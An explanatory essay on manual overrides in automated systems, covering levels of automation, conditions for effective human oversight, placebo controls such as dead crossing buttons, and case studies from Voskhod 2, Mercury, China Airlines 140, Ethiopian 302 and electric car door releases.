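# Manual overrides in automated systems: when they exist only in name, and when experts should use them

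## What a manual override is and what it needs in order to work

A manual override is a control or procedure that lets a person replace, stop or reverse what an automated system is doing or has decided. Examples include the stop button on a factory robot and the rule that lets a caseworker change the category a computer has assigned to a claimant. The operator is the person who supervises the system and may override it, whether that person is a pilot, driver, clinician, judge, caseworker or manager.

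Design standards treat an override as a basic requirement. *Automation*, a chapter of the human-factors standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2003, states that an automated system should "allow for manual override". The FAA wants the user to stay in command because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. It adds that the options a machine offers may not fit the situation. The one exception is that automation may block a user's action when the user has too little time to decide.

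### Five forms of override

The simplest manual override stops the machine. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a robot that helps a worker with assembly and may need a stop button. Stopping doesn't replace the machine's action with another, so it helps only where standing still is safe, as it is for an assembly robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

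Taking over goes further, because the person then does the machine's task. A driver who switches off the cruise control and works the accelerator herself has taken over control of the car's speed. This form of override needs an operator who can still do the job by hand.

A veto cancels one decision and leaves the machine running, while approval before action holds each decision back until a person confirms it. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) includes examples of both in its comparison of ship automation scales. At the "delegated" level of a British industry code, the control system reports what it is about to do and then does it unless the operator objects within a certain time. At degree A2 in the guidelines of Bureau Veritas, a certification agency, a person must confirm the ship's decisions. If the operator stops paying attention, a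 veto system carries on but an approval system halts, at least until the operator gets into the habit of confirming everything.

The last form is adjusting an output, as when a lecturer raises a mark that an AI grading system set too low. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) also count it as intervention when a person changes the system's inputs or passes the intervention on to someone else.

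### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

All these forms are part of what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the work from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea from a problem in space flight. Signals between the ground and a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so people on the ground cannot steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed dividing control between them and the systems on board. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe the same shift in air defence, where operators went from engaging one threat at a time to managing a pool of weapons through a computer.

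Sheridan's short undated essay *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. An override is an intervention, and it is only as good as the monitoring and diagnosis before it. Supervisory control also puts machinery between the operator and the process. In the diagram that Hawley and colleagues adapt from Sheridan, the operator deals with one computer, which sends commands to a second, which directs the process. An override sent through both computers works only while both are working, which is one reason to give the operator a way to control the second computer or the process directly.

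The scope for an override depends on how far the automation goes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions that a machine can take on: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For choosing and carrying out actions, automation is usually rated on a ten-level scale from Sheridan's work, which runs from no help, through advice, to action without consulting the operator. The kind of override available to the operator differs across the parts of this scale.

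| Level | What the computer does | What the operator can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Does the whole task |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | Disregards the advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes |
| 7–9 | Acts, and informs the operator always, on request, or only when its program so determines | Stops it, takes over or reverses the result, once the action has begun |
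| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | Nothing |

At level 7 and above, the operator learns of an action only after it happens, if at all, so the action must be reversible or the override very quick. The FAA advises designers to go no further than suggesting a preferred action (level 4) when a task carries greater uncertainty and risk. The need for speed, however, favours more automation. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars the Patriot air-defence system engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators only monitoring. It succeeded against the missiles, but misclassified tracks also led it to engage friendly forces an unacceptable number of times.

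### Five conditions

An override's place on such a scale shows what the operator may do in principle. For the override to improve an outcome, five things must be true when it is needed.

1. The control acts on the machine. Using it alters what the machine does, or cancels the effects. A broken stop button fails here, and so does an objection form that nobody reads.
2. The operator has permission to use it, in practice as well as on paper. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a Polish case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.
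3. The operator notices the need. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles on which so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander.
4. The operator has the time and the skill to act. In the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, lecturers and other specialists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.
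5. The operator's judgment is better than the machine's in that case. An adviser may know something about a job seeker that the profiling data leave out, or may simply dislike the result.

An override that meets the first four conditions will change the outcome. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the fifth.

### The four requirements for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, drawing on moral philosophy, produced a similar list for human oversight of AI. They hold that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has four things.

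Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that malfunctions or taking an action that the workplace disregards by default. Epistemic access is knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which severe lack of sleep or boredom can prevent. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else whose interests are at stake. On this account, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

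These four requirements largely match the five conditions. Causal power corresponds to having a control that acts on the machine, and epistemic access corresponds to noticing the need to override and knowing what to do. The lists differ on permission, which is not a separate requirement among the four. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may leave a wrong output alone, and they class this as a problem of intentions. The EDPS restates self-control as "agency", the ability to override when appropriate, and argues that operators can exercise it only if they do not fear consequences from their employer. It seems better to keep permission separate when judging a real override, because an organisation that attributes the problem to the operator's intentions will retrain the operator, when the operator's manager may be the one who needs to change.

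The other difference is that none of the four requirements is about whether the overseer judges better than the system does. One could stretch "sufficient knowledge" to cover this, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is sufficient in a given setting. But a well-informed, alert and conscientious radiologist may still be less accurate than the software on a certain kind of scan. The EDPS comes closer to addressing this, because it defines oversight as effective only if human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

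Unlike the five conditions, the four requirements take motive into account. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admission system and overwrites its output wherever people of colour rank highly. Under the five conditions, this is a working override that rests on bad judgment. That description is true, but it omits the racist motive, which is the most important fact about the case.

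### How the conditions multiply

The first four conditions must all hold on the same occasion, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of them holds on 90% of the occasions when someone needs to override the machine, and that they are independent of one another. Then the chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.656,

or about 66%. The override fails on a third of the occasions that call for it, although an inspector who looked at any one condition would find it met nine times in ten. To bring the whole up to 90%, each condition would have to hold about 97.4% of the time. A single weak condition also drags everything down with it: three at 99% and one at 50% give about 49%, and perfecting the three good ones would add barely more than a percentage point.

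The percentages must be measured at times when an override is needed, because a supervisor who is attentive for 90% of a quiet shift may be attentive for much less of the minute in which they need to intervene.

Independence is the doubtful part. In general the second probability has to be the chance that the second condition holds given that the first one does, and so on down the line:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3).

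If each condition holds 90% of the time, the override can work anywhere from 60% of the time, if no two conditions ever fail on the same occasion, to 90%, if they always fail together.

There are good reasons to expect these requirements to fail together. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure can keep an overseer from understanding a warning, and also from pressing the button if the chance to overwrite an output lasts only a split second. They expect exhaustion to weaken both knowledge and self-control, and training to strengthen all four of their requirements. In the Polish job centres, advisers who met resistance from managers also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Lack of permission may also reduce attention, since an operator who cannot change anything has little reason to stay informed. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a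 study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to the crash, than participants who had one. These are self-reports, which may not reflect what participants actually knew.

When the four conditions tend to fail together, the override works more often on average but is less reliable in the worst case. If one emergency in ten is so fast that all four conditions fail, and all four hold in the other nine, the override never works in a fast emergency but works 90% of the time overall. If each condition still held 90% of the time but failed independently of the others, the override would work only 66% of the time.

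### Two opposite failures

A nominal override exists on the panel or in the rules but cannot, in practice, change the outcome. The opposite failure occurs when an override works but the operator uses it against a machine that was right. Sterz and colleagues recognise both failures. They note that people may rely on a system so heavily that they miss its errors, while people who trust it too little or are overconfident may override accurate and fair outputs. They add that in a badly designed job, some workers may deliberately overwrite outputs to feel needed. Human-factors researchers use "misuse" to mean relying on automation when one should not, and "disuse" to mean ignoring or switching off automation that would have done better.

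The remedies conflict with each other. A faster control that requires no paperwork makes it easier to correct the machine when it is wrong, but also easier to override it when it is right. Requiring written reasons discourages careless overrides along with some that are needed.

The number of overrides also doesn't show which failure is present. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could have had a good tool and sound reasons to trust it, or they could have stopped reviewing its output. To tell which, an auditor would have to know how often the algorithm was wrong when officers agreed with it and how often it was right when they disagreed.

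## Why designers fit overrides that do little

The first thing to find out about an override is why it is there. Its designers may have meant it to let an operator step in when the automation fails, or they may have wanted to reassure the operator or satisfy a profession. An owner may also have kept an old control because removing it costs money. An override that exists for reasons other than handling failures can still work, but nobody had much reason to make it work well.

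### Vostok and Voskhod 2

The Soviet spacecraft Vostok carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961. Its control panel had 4 switches and 35 indicators, while that of its American counterpart, Mercury, had 56 and 76, according to the historian Slava Gerovitch in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*. Both craft could fly with nobody aboard, but a Mercury astronaut could override the automatic system in many tasks, such as separating from the booster and releasing the parachute. In an emergency, a Vostok cosmonaut could manually control only the craft's orientation and the firing of the retrorocket, which slowed it for descent.

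On Gagarin's flight, the designers put a digital lock on the manual orientation system in case he became mentally unstable and did damage. They debated whether to radio him the combination in an emergency or give it to him beforehand, and decided to put it in a sealed envelope in the cabin. Before launch, two people each told Gagarin the combination, without the other's knowledge, so that he would not waste time opening the envelope. This made the override easier to use than the official procedure implied, but weakened the lock's protection against an unstable cosmonaut.

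According to Gerovitch, the puzzle is why Vostok had manual control at all. Its designers had won approval for the craft partly by promising that it could also serve as an unmanned reconnaissance satellite, so it had to be fully automatic. They finished the automatic control system by early 1960 and only then began work on a manual one. Manual control was meant to provide a backup and widen the period in which a controlled descent was possible, but its most important purpose was to support the cosmonaut psychologically. Boris Raushenbakh, whose department designed the controls, said that the cosmonaut "must be convinced" that he could save himself if both ground control and the automatic system failed.

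A dummy control could have produced the same conviction. Vostok's manual control was real, and cosmonauts on later flights tested it successfully in orbit. But its designers thought a failure that would require it was unlikely, and they sacrificed manual control when they needed space in the cabin. They rebuilt Vostok first for a crew of three and then, as Voskhod 2, for a spacewalk. To fit the new equipment, they moved the instrument panel and the optical sight from the front of the cabin to the left side, and moved the hand controller too.

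In March 1965 Pavel Beliaev and Alexei Leonov were preparing to bring Voskhod 2 home when its automatic attitude correction failed. Because of an error in its mathematical model, the system registered the orientation engines as faulty and shut them down. Without the correct attitude, another automatic check blocked the retrorocket. Ground control told the crew to orient the craft by hand, which they did as follows:

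1. Both men unbuckled and left their seats, because they could not look through the sight or work the controller while sitting in them.
2. Beliaev took off his helmet, since he could not bend his neck in it.
3. He lay down across both seats, the only position in which he could get both hands to the controls.
4. Leonov crawled under his own seat and held Beliaev by the torso, to stop him floating up and blocking the sight.
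5. Once the craft was pointing the right way, both men returned to their seats to balance it, and only then fired the retrorocket.

The crew took 30 or 40 seconds to get back into their seats and a few more to check the orientation. A craft in low orbit covers 7 to 8 km a second, so a delay of that length moves the landing point by about 200 to 300 km. Voskhod 2 overshot and came down in thick forest, where the two men sheltered in their capsule from wolves for two nights before rescuers reached them.

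The override had saved the crew's lives, but its layout had made it slow. The investigating commission noted that the crew could not control the ship manually from their seats, and criticised them for breaking the rules. It dropped both criticisms from its final report, one in exchange for the other. A later designer who relied on that report would not have learned of the override's most important fault.

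### Manual control on Mercury

The Mercury spacecraft had a more usable override, and Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, a magazine essay on when people should overrule automation, describes two flights on which the pilot needed it. On the first American orbital flight, John Glenn's automatic attitude control began to malfunction over California, and its thrusters used up fuel that he needed for re-entry. Glenn switched to manual control to save fuel. When it was time for re-entry, he reset the gyroscopes and tried the automatic system again. It worked, and he corrected a small remaining error by hand.

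When the automatic system failed on the last Mercury flight, Gordon Cooper lined the capsule up on all three axes with the hand controller, fired the retrorockets himself and landed on target. Beliaev faced much the same problem but could reach his controls less easily, and he did worse. These are only two flights, though, and they differed in more than their cabins.

The same controls also caused trouble. Alan Shepard, the first American in space, tested the manual attitude control and forgot to turn it off when he switched back to automatic, which wasted fuel. Scott Carpenter started his re-entry late and left both systems running for 10 minutes. He ran out of fuel during the descent and landed 250 miles past his target. A working override lets the operator make mistakes that a passenger cannot, which is the best argument the Vostok designers had for their lock.

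### Crossing buttons and office thermostats

A placebo control is one kind of nominal override, a button or setting that appears to work but is connected to nothing. *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button* (Luo, 2004), a New York Times report, cited the city's count that more than 2,500 of New York's 3,250 crossing buttons did nothing and about 750 worked. The reporter's random survey of more than 30 intersections found one working button, fewer than the seven or so expected from the city's figures. CNN later reported that about 100 of 1,000 remaining buttons worked.

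The city meant these pedestrian buttons to work when it began installing them in about 1964, at places where a small street met a major road. The major road kept its green light until a pedestrian pressed the button or a car on the small street tripped a sensor, and the light changed about 90 seconds later. As traffic grew, cars tripped the sensors constantly, and the buttons interfered with the computers that had begun to coordinate the lights. The city had switched off most of the buttons by the late 1980s, but left them and their signs in place. Removing them would have cost about $1 million.

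Office thermostats are a less innocent case. Journalists have long reported that thermostats in many American offices do nothing, and according to Smithsonian Magazine, they are there to keep employees from angrily calling the landlord or the heating technician. Other thermostats work, but only slightly. Suppose a central computer holds a building at 22 °C and lets each office shift that by at most 1 °C, although the dial runs from 16 to 32. An employee who turns the dial down to 16 asks for six degrees of cooling and gets one. An inspector who checked only whether the dial had any effect would pass it.

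### Do sham controls satisfy people?

The usual defence of a placebo control is that people like having it. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) supports this with a study of social media feeds. Some participants had a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were but in fact shuffled them at random. Participants were more satisfied when they had a control, whether or not it worked, and the sham slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

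A larger study found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues analysed results from 762 people in a probability sample of American adults. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Depending on the group, they had no control, a working popularity slider, a slider that only shuffled the feed, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 of a point on a seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments with a total of 123 regular Twitter users found a similarly small effect.

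The average is low partly because only 28% of those who had the sham slider touched it. Those who did felt slightly more in control, which in turn made them slightly more satisfied. Using the slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. This comparison is weaker than the one between groups because participants chose whether to use the slider, although the researchers adjusted for several differences between them. Neither the swap button nor a shuffled feed without a control helped, so the slider's benefit most likely came from people expecting it to improve the feed.

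Hsu and colleagues also suggest why the earlier effect was so large. Participants in the 2018 study saw ten posts at a time, and moving the slider, even when its effect was random, brought up posts they would not otherwise have seen. Part of the apparent placebo effect may therefore have come from the benefit of seeing more posts.

The wider theory behind placebo controls is also in some doubt. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who had been given one, and many psychologists concluded that choice creates an "illusion of control". *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) offers simpler explanations. People may like the ticket they picked, or may fear they would regret giving up a winner.

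They then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people bet on a number they had either chosen or received at random. When every number had the same chance of winning, both groups bet 18 cents on average. When some numbers had better chances, choosers bet 25 cents and the others 20. In a few experiments, choosers rated their own option as slightly more likely to win, but this seems to have come from beliefs they already held. For example, someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will pick it if allowed to. In the last two experiments, 33% and 26% of those who gave estimates before any box was chosen or assigned already thought the odds were unequal, although they had been told the odds were equal.

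These results are evidence against the idea that choice creates false confidence. But a pedestrian at a crossing is pressing a button, not choosing between identical options, and Klusowski and colleagues did not test whether active involvement creates an illusion. Langer defended dead buttons to CNN on the grounds that doing something usually feels better than doing nothing. She may well be right, but in the best measurement so far, a sham control increased comfort by only a small fraction of a point, which is a weak reason to deceive anyone.

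### Harmless comfort and false belief

At most crossings the deception matters little. Michael Primeggia, the New York traffic official whom Luo interviewed, saw no harm in the dead buttons because the walk signal comes regardless. The buttons may even help, since The Economist's *The pros and cons of placebo buttons* (2019) reports that pedestrians who press a button are less likely to cross before the signal changes. It is hard to know how much of this the button causes, because patient people may be more inclined to press it.

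The harm of fake crossing buttons is that pedestrians may ignore the ones that work. In New York, the working buttons are at crossings where the walk signal comes only if someone presses the button or a car trips the sensor. A pedestrian who thinks the button is fake and doesn't press it may wait for a signal that never comes, or cross against the light. Traffic engineers in Philadelphia and Bethlehem told WHYY's *Streetsplainer* that their buttons work, yet people there assume that they don't.

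In an emergency, an operator who wrongly believes that an override works can lose time he needs for something else. In a hypothetical case, he has 60 seconds to prevent an accident, and shutting off the power by hand takes 45. If he first spends 20 seconds on a stop button that doesn't work, he will be too late. Without the button, he would have had 15 seconds to spare.

An operator may be slow to realise that the button does nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that users often held themselves responsible when a control did not do what they expected, even when it was working at random. An operator who thinks he pressed the button wrongly will probably press it again. He is also less likely to report a fault, so the people who maintain the system may not hear of it.

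There can still be good reasons to limit what an operator can do. An article in Behavioral Scientist discusses whether a big red stop button in a self-driving car has to be connected to anything. If passengers tended to stop the car in the middle of a motorway, a dead button would be safer than a live one. But a designer can also prevent bad interventions by leaving the button out, or by restricting it openly, as the Vostok designers did with their lock, so that nobody relies on a control they don't have. Hsu and colleagues allow that deception may be justified in rare cases where the user would endorse it, but it is hard to imagine an operator endorsing a fake emergency stop.

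### Telling the motives apart

Raushenbakh wanted the same control to provide reassurance and a backup, and a working override can do both. Reassurance requires only that the operator believe in the control, but a backup has to work in a real failure, when the crew is strapped in and time is short. If an organisation says its override is a backup, an inspector can ask who last used it under those conditions and how long it took.

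Professional status was a strong motive on Mercury. The astronauts were test pilots, and a chimpanzee had flown in the capsule before any of them. Behavioral Scientist describes how they pressed for a window and for manual control of the thrusters, the re-entry and the rocket itself, and got everything except control of the rocket. Soviet cosmonauts also complained about "the domination of automata", but they had less influence over the design because Korolev's bureau designed the spacecraft while the Air Force trained the crews. Gerovitch concludes that the balance of power among such groups strongly influenced how tasks were divided between the crew and the automatic system. Concern for status can lead to a good override, as Glenn and Cooper found, but it doesn't show which functions a crew will need to control in an emergency.

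When a control stays in place because removing it costs money, its original purpose doesn't show whether it still works. New York's buttons worked when the city installed them. The city removed about 500 during major reconstruction projects and left the rest because, Primeggia told Luo, there was always a better use for the money.

Legal cover is the hardest motive to document, since few companies would write it down. A firm that offers a setting can say that its users had a choice, just as an employer can blame an operator who had an override and did not use it. This may not protect the firm. Hsu and colleagues recall that Facebook offered a "Friends Only" sharing setting but still passed the data to outside apps that those friends used, and that a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. The US Federal Trade Commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable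 consumer about something that affects their choices. A privacy setting that doesn't work as labeled could easily meet that test.

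## Tracing what the control does inside the machine

A control that works when an inspector tries it may fail in an emergency, when the machine is in another mode, moving faster or short of electrical power. To find out whether it would, the inspector has to trace the path from the control to the part that moves, first in the drawings and manuals and then on the machine or an accurate simulator.

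It is best to begin at the far end, by listing everything that can produce the movement. A crane's load may move because the hoist turns or because the arm tilts, so a lever that stops only the hoist doesn't stop the load. The inspector then asks five questions about the control:

1. In which modes does the machine ignore it? A control may work in one phase of operation and do nothing in the next. Some aircraft also refuse any command that would exceed a set limit.
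2. How much force does it need? The answer may change with speed or load.
3. What else does it switch off? Cutting the power to a faulty motor may also disable the quickest way to undo what the motor has done.
4. Does the machine work against it? If part of the automation is still running, it may treat the operator's correction as a disturbance and compensate for it.
5. Can the person find and reach it? The test is whether they can do so in the dark, in a hurry and from where they will be sitting, which the crew of Voskhod 2 could not.

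### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 flying from Taipei crashed while landing in Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The engines and flight controls had not failed, and the weather did not contribute to the crash.

Two parts of an A300's tail raise and lower its nose. The stabiliser is the small horizontal wing, and the elevator is the hinged surface along its rear edge. A pilot moves the elevator by pushing or pulling the control wheel. The pilot or the autopilot can also tilt the whole stabiliser to "trim" the aircraft, which means balancing it so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling. The stabiliser has about three times the elevator's area, so if the two are moved far enough in opposing directions, the stabiliser overpowers the elevator.

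The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb. The lever is just below the knobs of the thrust levers and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around the knobs. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

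| Seconds after the lever | What the crew did | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggered go-around mode at about 1,070 feet | Thrust rose and the aircraft levelled off, above its proper descent path |
| 13 | One of the pilots engaged both autopilots while the first officer pushed the wheel forward | The autopilots engaged in go-around mode and began to tilt the stabiliser nose-up |
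| 15 to 34 | First officer kept pushing, and apparently pressed the trim switch on the wheel three times | The switch had no effect, and the stabiliser went from 5.3° to its limit of 12.3° |
| 44 | First officer disconnected the autopilots | The stabiliser stayed where it was |
| 52 | First officer could not get the nose down | Stall protection began to apply full thrust, which pushed the nose up further |
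| 58 | Captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward | The aircraft began to climb |
| 66 | Captain gave up the landing and added thrust | The nose rose to almost 53° and the aircraft stalled |
| 100 | | The aircraft hit the ground |

For half a minute the override seemed to work. The first officer's pushing moved the elevator, and the aircraft descended towards its proper path. But he had taken over only the elevator, the smaller of the two surfaces. The autopilot still controlled the stabiliser and responded to each push by trimming it further the other way. When he finally disconnected the autopilots, the aircraft was in a much worse state than when they had engaged.

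In most modes, a force of 15 kilograms on the wheel would have disconnected the autopilot. According to the FAA's review of the accident, *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, the designers exempted the landing and go-around modes. In those modes, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator, but no amount of force would disconnect the autopilot from the stabiliser. The crew's manual explained that this override protected the pilot if the autopilot behaved abnormally. It also warned that pushing against the autopilot could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim. The commission thought pilots might read this as both recommending and forbidding the override, since the manual gave no criterion for when to use it.

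Other controls would have worked. The pilots could have immediately pressed the autopilot's disconnect button or turned the manual trim wheel beside them, which overrides the automatic trim. They could also have left go-around mode by selecting both a new vertical mode and a new lateral one. The crew probably pressed only the landing mode button, which did nothing.

The cockpit also gave the pilots no obvious sign that the stabiliser was moving. The trim wheels turned silently in the dark, outside the pilots' normal view. Airbus had originally designed a warning sound for stabiliser movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators then asked for it to come on less during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command.

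The captain repeatedly told the first officer to push, and the commission could not establish why. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, or he may have believed that the first officer had already cancelled go-around mode. Or he may have learned on the Boeing 747, which he had flown earlier, that a pilot could overpower the autopilot by hand. This is plausible, because the NTSB (1994), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, explained in a letter to the FAA that pilots who oppose the autopilot on Boeing and Douglas airliners can disconnect it in several ways, including by force on the control column, in every mode and at every altitude. If this was his reason, a habit that was safe on a 747 had become dangerous on an A300. He could also have learned the habit on the A300, which let pilots use the wheel to help the autopilot while it was capturing the approach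 path.

Training may not have corrected the belief, because the captain had practised in a simulator in Thailand that, according to French and Taiwanese officials, did not reproduce this override in go-around mode. The commission couldn't determine whether that mattered. Since a simulator may differ from the aircraft in this way, an inspector who uses one has to check that it behaves like the aircraft in the mode in question.

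### The modification that China Airlines postponed

Airbus had known of the problem for years. Crews had pushed against the autopilot and ended up badly out of trim in 1985, at Helsinki in 1989 and at Moscow in 1991. The Moscow aircraft pitched up to about 88 degrees, then climbed and fell four times before its crew recovered it. The Helsinki captain recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.

In June 1993 Airbus offered a change to the flight control computers so that 15 kilograms of force on the control wheel would also disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", not "mandatory". China Airlines judged it not urgent and decided to modify each computer when it next needed repair. The airline had sent eight computers for repair in 1992, so this may have seemed a reasonable schedule. But none broke down between June 1993 and the accident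 ten months later, so the airline modified none of them.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of its abnormal state. It put much of the blame for the delay on Airbus, which had not clearly explained the technical background of the earlier incidents, and it criticised the French authorities for not requiring the change sooner. It also listed failures by the crew, including poor coordination and the captain's delay in taking control. After the crash, China Airlines finished the modification in less than five months.

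The NTSB thought the modification did not go far enough, because a pilot below 400 feet could still drive the stabiliser to its limit by pushing. It asked the FAA to require training on the hazard, an autopilot that disconnects under a specified input at any altitude and in any mode, and a clear alert whenever the stabiliser moves. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Safety Recommendations* asked for better training and similar changes to the aircraft. The Commission acknowledged that training is of limited help to a crew under high stress using a function they rarely need, so it asked France and Airbus to review the whole design with human behaviour in mind.

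### Ethiopian 302

A stabiliser also brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. This time the stabiliser pushed the nose down, and the crew used the override their procedures prescribed.

The stabiliser moved because of software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to lift the nose when it was already high. MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down for up to about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches under his thumb, but it could start again five seconds after he let go. It used a single sensor, and on flight 302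 that sensor showed about 75 degrees while the one on the other side showed 15.

Pulling back on the control column didn't stop MCAS. On a 737, pulling back normally interrupts a nose-down trim command, but Boeing designed MCAS to act while a pilot was pulling, so it bypassed that cutoff.

Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 2019 gives the stabiliser's position in units, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. MCAS first moved it from 4.6 to 2.1. The crew trimmed it back to 2.4 with the thumb switches, and MCAS then moved it down to 0.4. The crew trimmed it back up to 2.3, and the first officer called for the cutout switches.

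On the MAX, either of these two switches cut the power to the electric trim motor. That stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the thumb switches, the quickest way to undo what MCAS had done. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic commands, so the pilots could still use electric trim.

The crew still had a hand wheel, connected to the stabiliser by cables. The first officer tried it and reported that it was not working. The wheel was probably intact, but the force it needed depended on the airspeed and on what the pilots were doing with the column. To hold the nose up they were pulling hard, which raised the elevator and put a load on the stabiliser that resisted the very movement they wanted. Such loads grow with the square of the airspeed. At 340 knots, the MAX's maximum operating speed, they are

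(340 / 250)² ≈ 1.85

times what they are at 250 knots, and flight 302 was going faster than 340, with its engines still near take-off thrust. Older Boeing manuals described a remedy in which the pilots ease the column forward to relieve the load, turn the wheel while the nose drops, then pull up and repeat. A crew near the ground with a nose-down aircraft would have found that hard to attempt.

The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches about two and a half minutes after the cutout. The stabiliser moved, so the crew must have turned the power back on. That also restored power to MCAS, which was still using wrong readings from the sensor. Five seconds after the last input, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

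Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributes the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and describes the system's action as unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but said the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. After Lion Air 610, also a MAX, crashed in October 2018, Boeing had told airlines in a bulletin that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces on the column before using the cutout switches. The NTSB believed this would have kept the forces manageable.

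The recorded positions support the NTSB on this point. The crew's second use of the thumb switches raised the stabiliser by 1.9 units, so the switches worked. Another 2.3 units would have returned it to where it was before MCAS acted. Reducing thrust would also have helped. But the bulletin said in a note that pilots could use the electric trim, and it did not mention MCAS by name. The crew were reading or remembering the bulletin while a stall warning shook the captain's column and the airspeed displays disagreed.

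Both accounts can be true, since one is about whether the aircraft was recoverable and the other is about why it needed recovering. The important fact for judging the override is that the cutout worked well only if the pilots did something else first. A pilot who sees the stabiliser running away has good reason to cut its power immediately, but on the MAX this could leave him with a wheel he couldn't turn.

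### Hidden door releases in cars

Many newer cars open their doors electrically. The occupant presses a button, which signals a latch that needs power from the car's low-voltage system. If a crash cuts that power, the button does nothing and the occupant needs a mechanical release. On a 2022 Tesla Model 3, the front doors have one on the inside, ahead of the window switch, but the rear doors have none, according to *Big Changes Are Coming to Electric Vehicle Door Handles*, a report by CarComplaints. Without power, people in the front can still open their doors, though the release is hard to find, but people in the back have no mechanical way to open theirs.

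The same report describes a driver in Georgia whose Model 3 lost power in a head-on collision and caught fire. He told regulators he did not know where the release was. He had a broken hip and a broken arm, but he climbed into the back and smashed a window with his legs.

He asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the 179,000 Model 3s of that model year. The agency refused on 24 July 2026. It knew of no other such complaint and thought a safety defect unlikely. The number of complaints is a poor measure of this danger, because few crashes both cut the power and start a fire, and people who die in them can't file complaints. NHTSA did grant a separate petition and began work on a rule to require a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all motor vehicles, as quoted in Stumpf's *Tesla's Controversial Door Handles Could Trigger New Safety Rules*.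 Kovac (2026) warns in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* that any new standard could take years.

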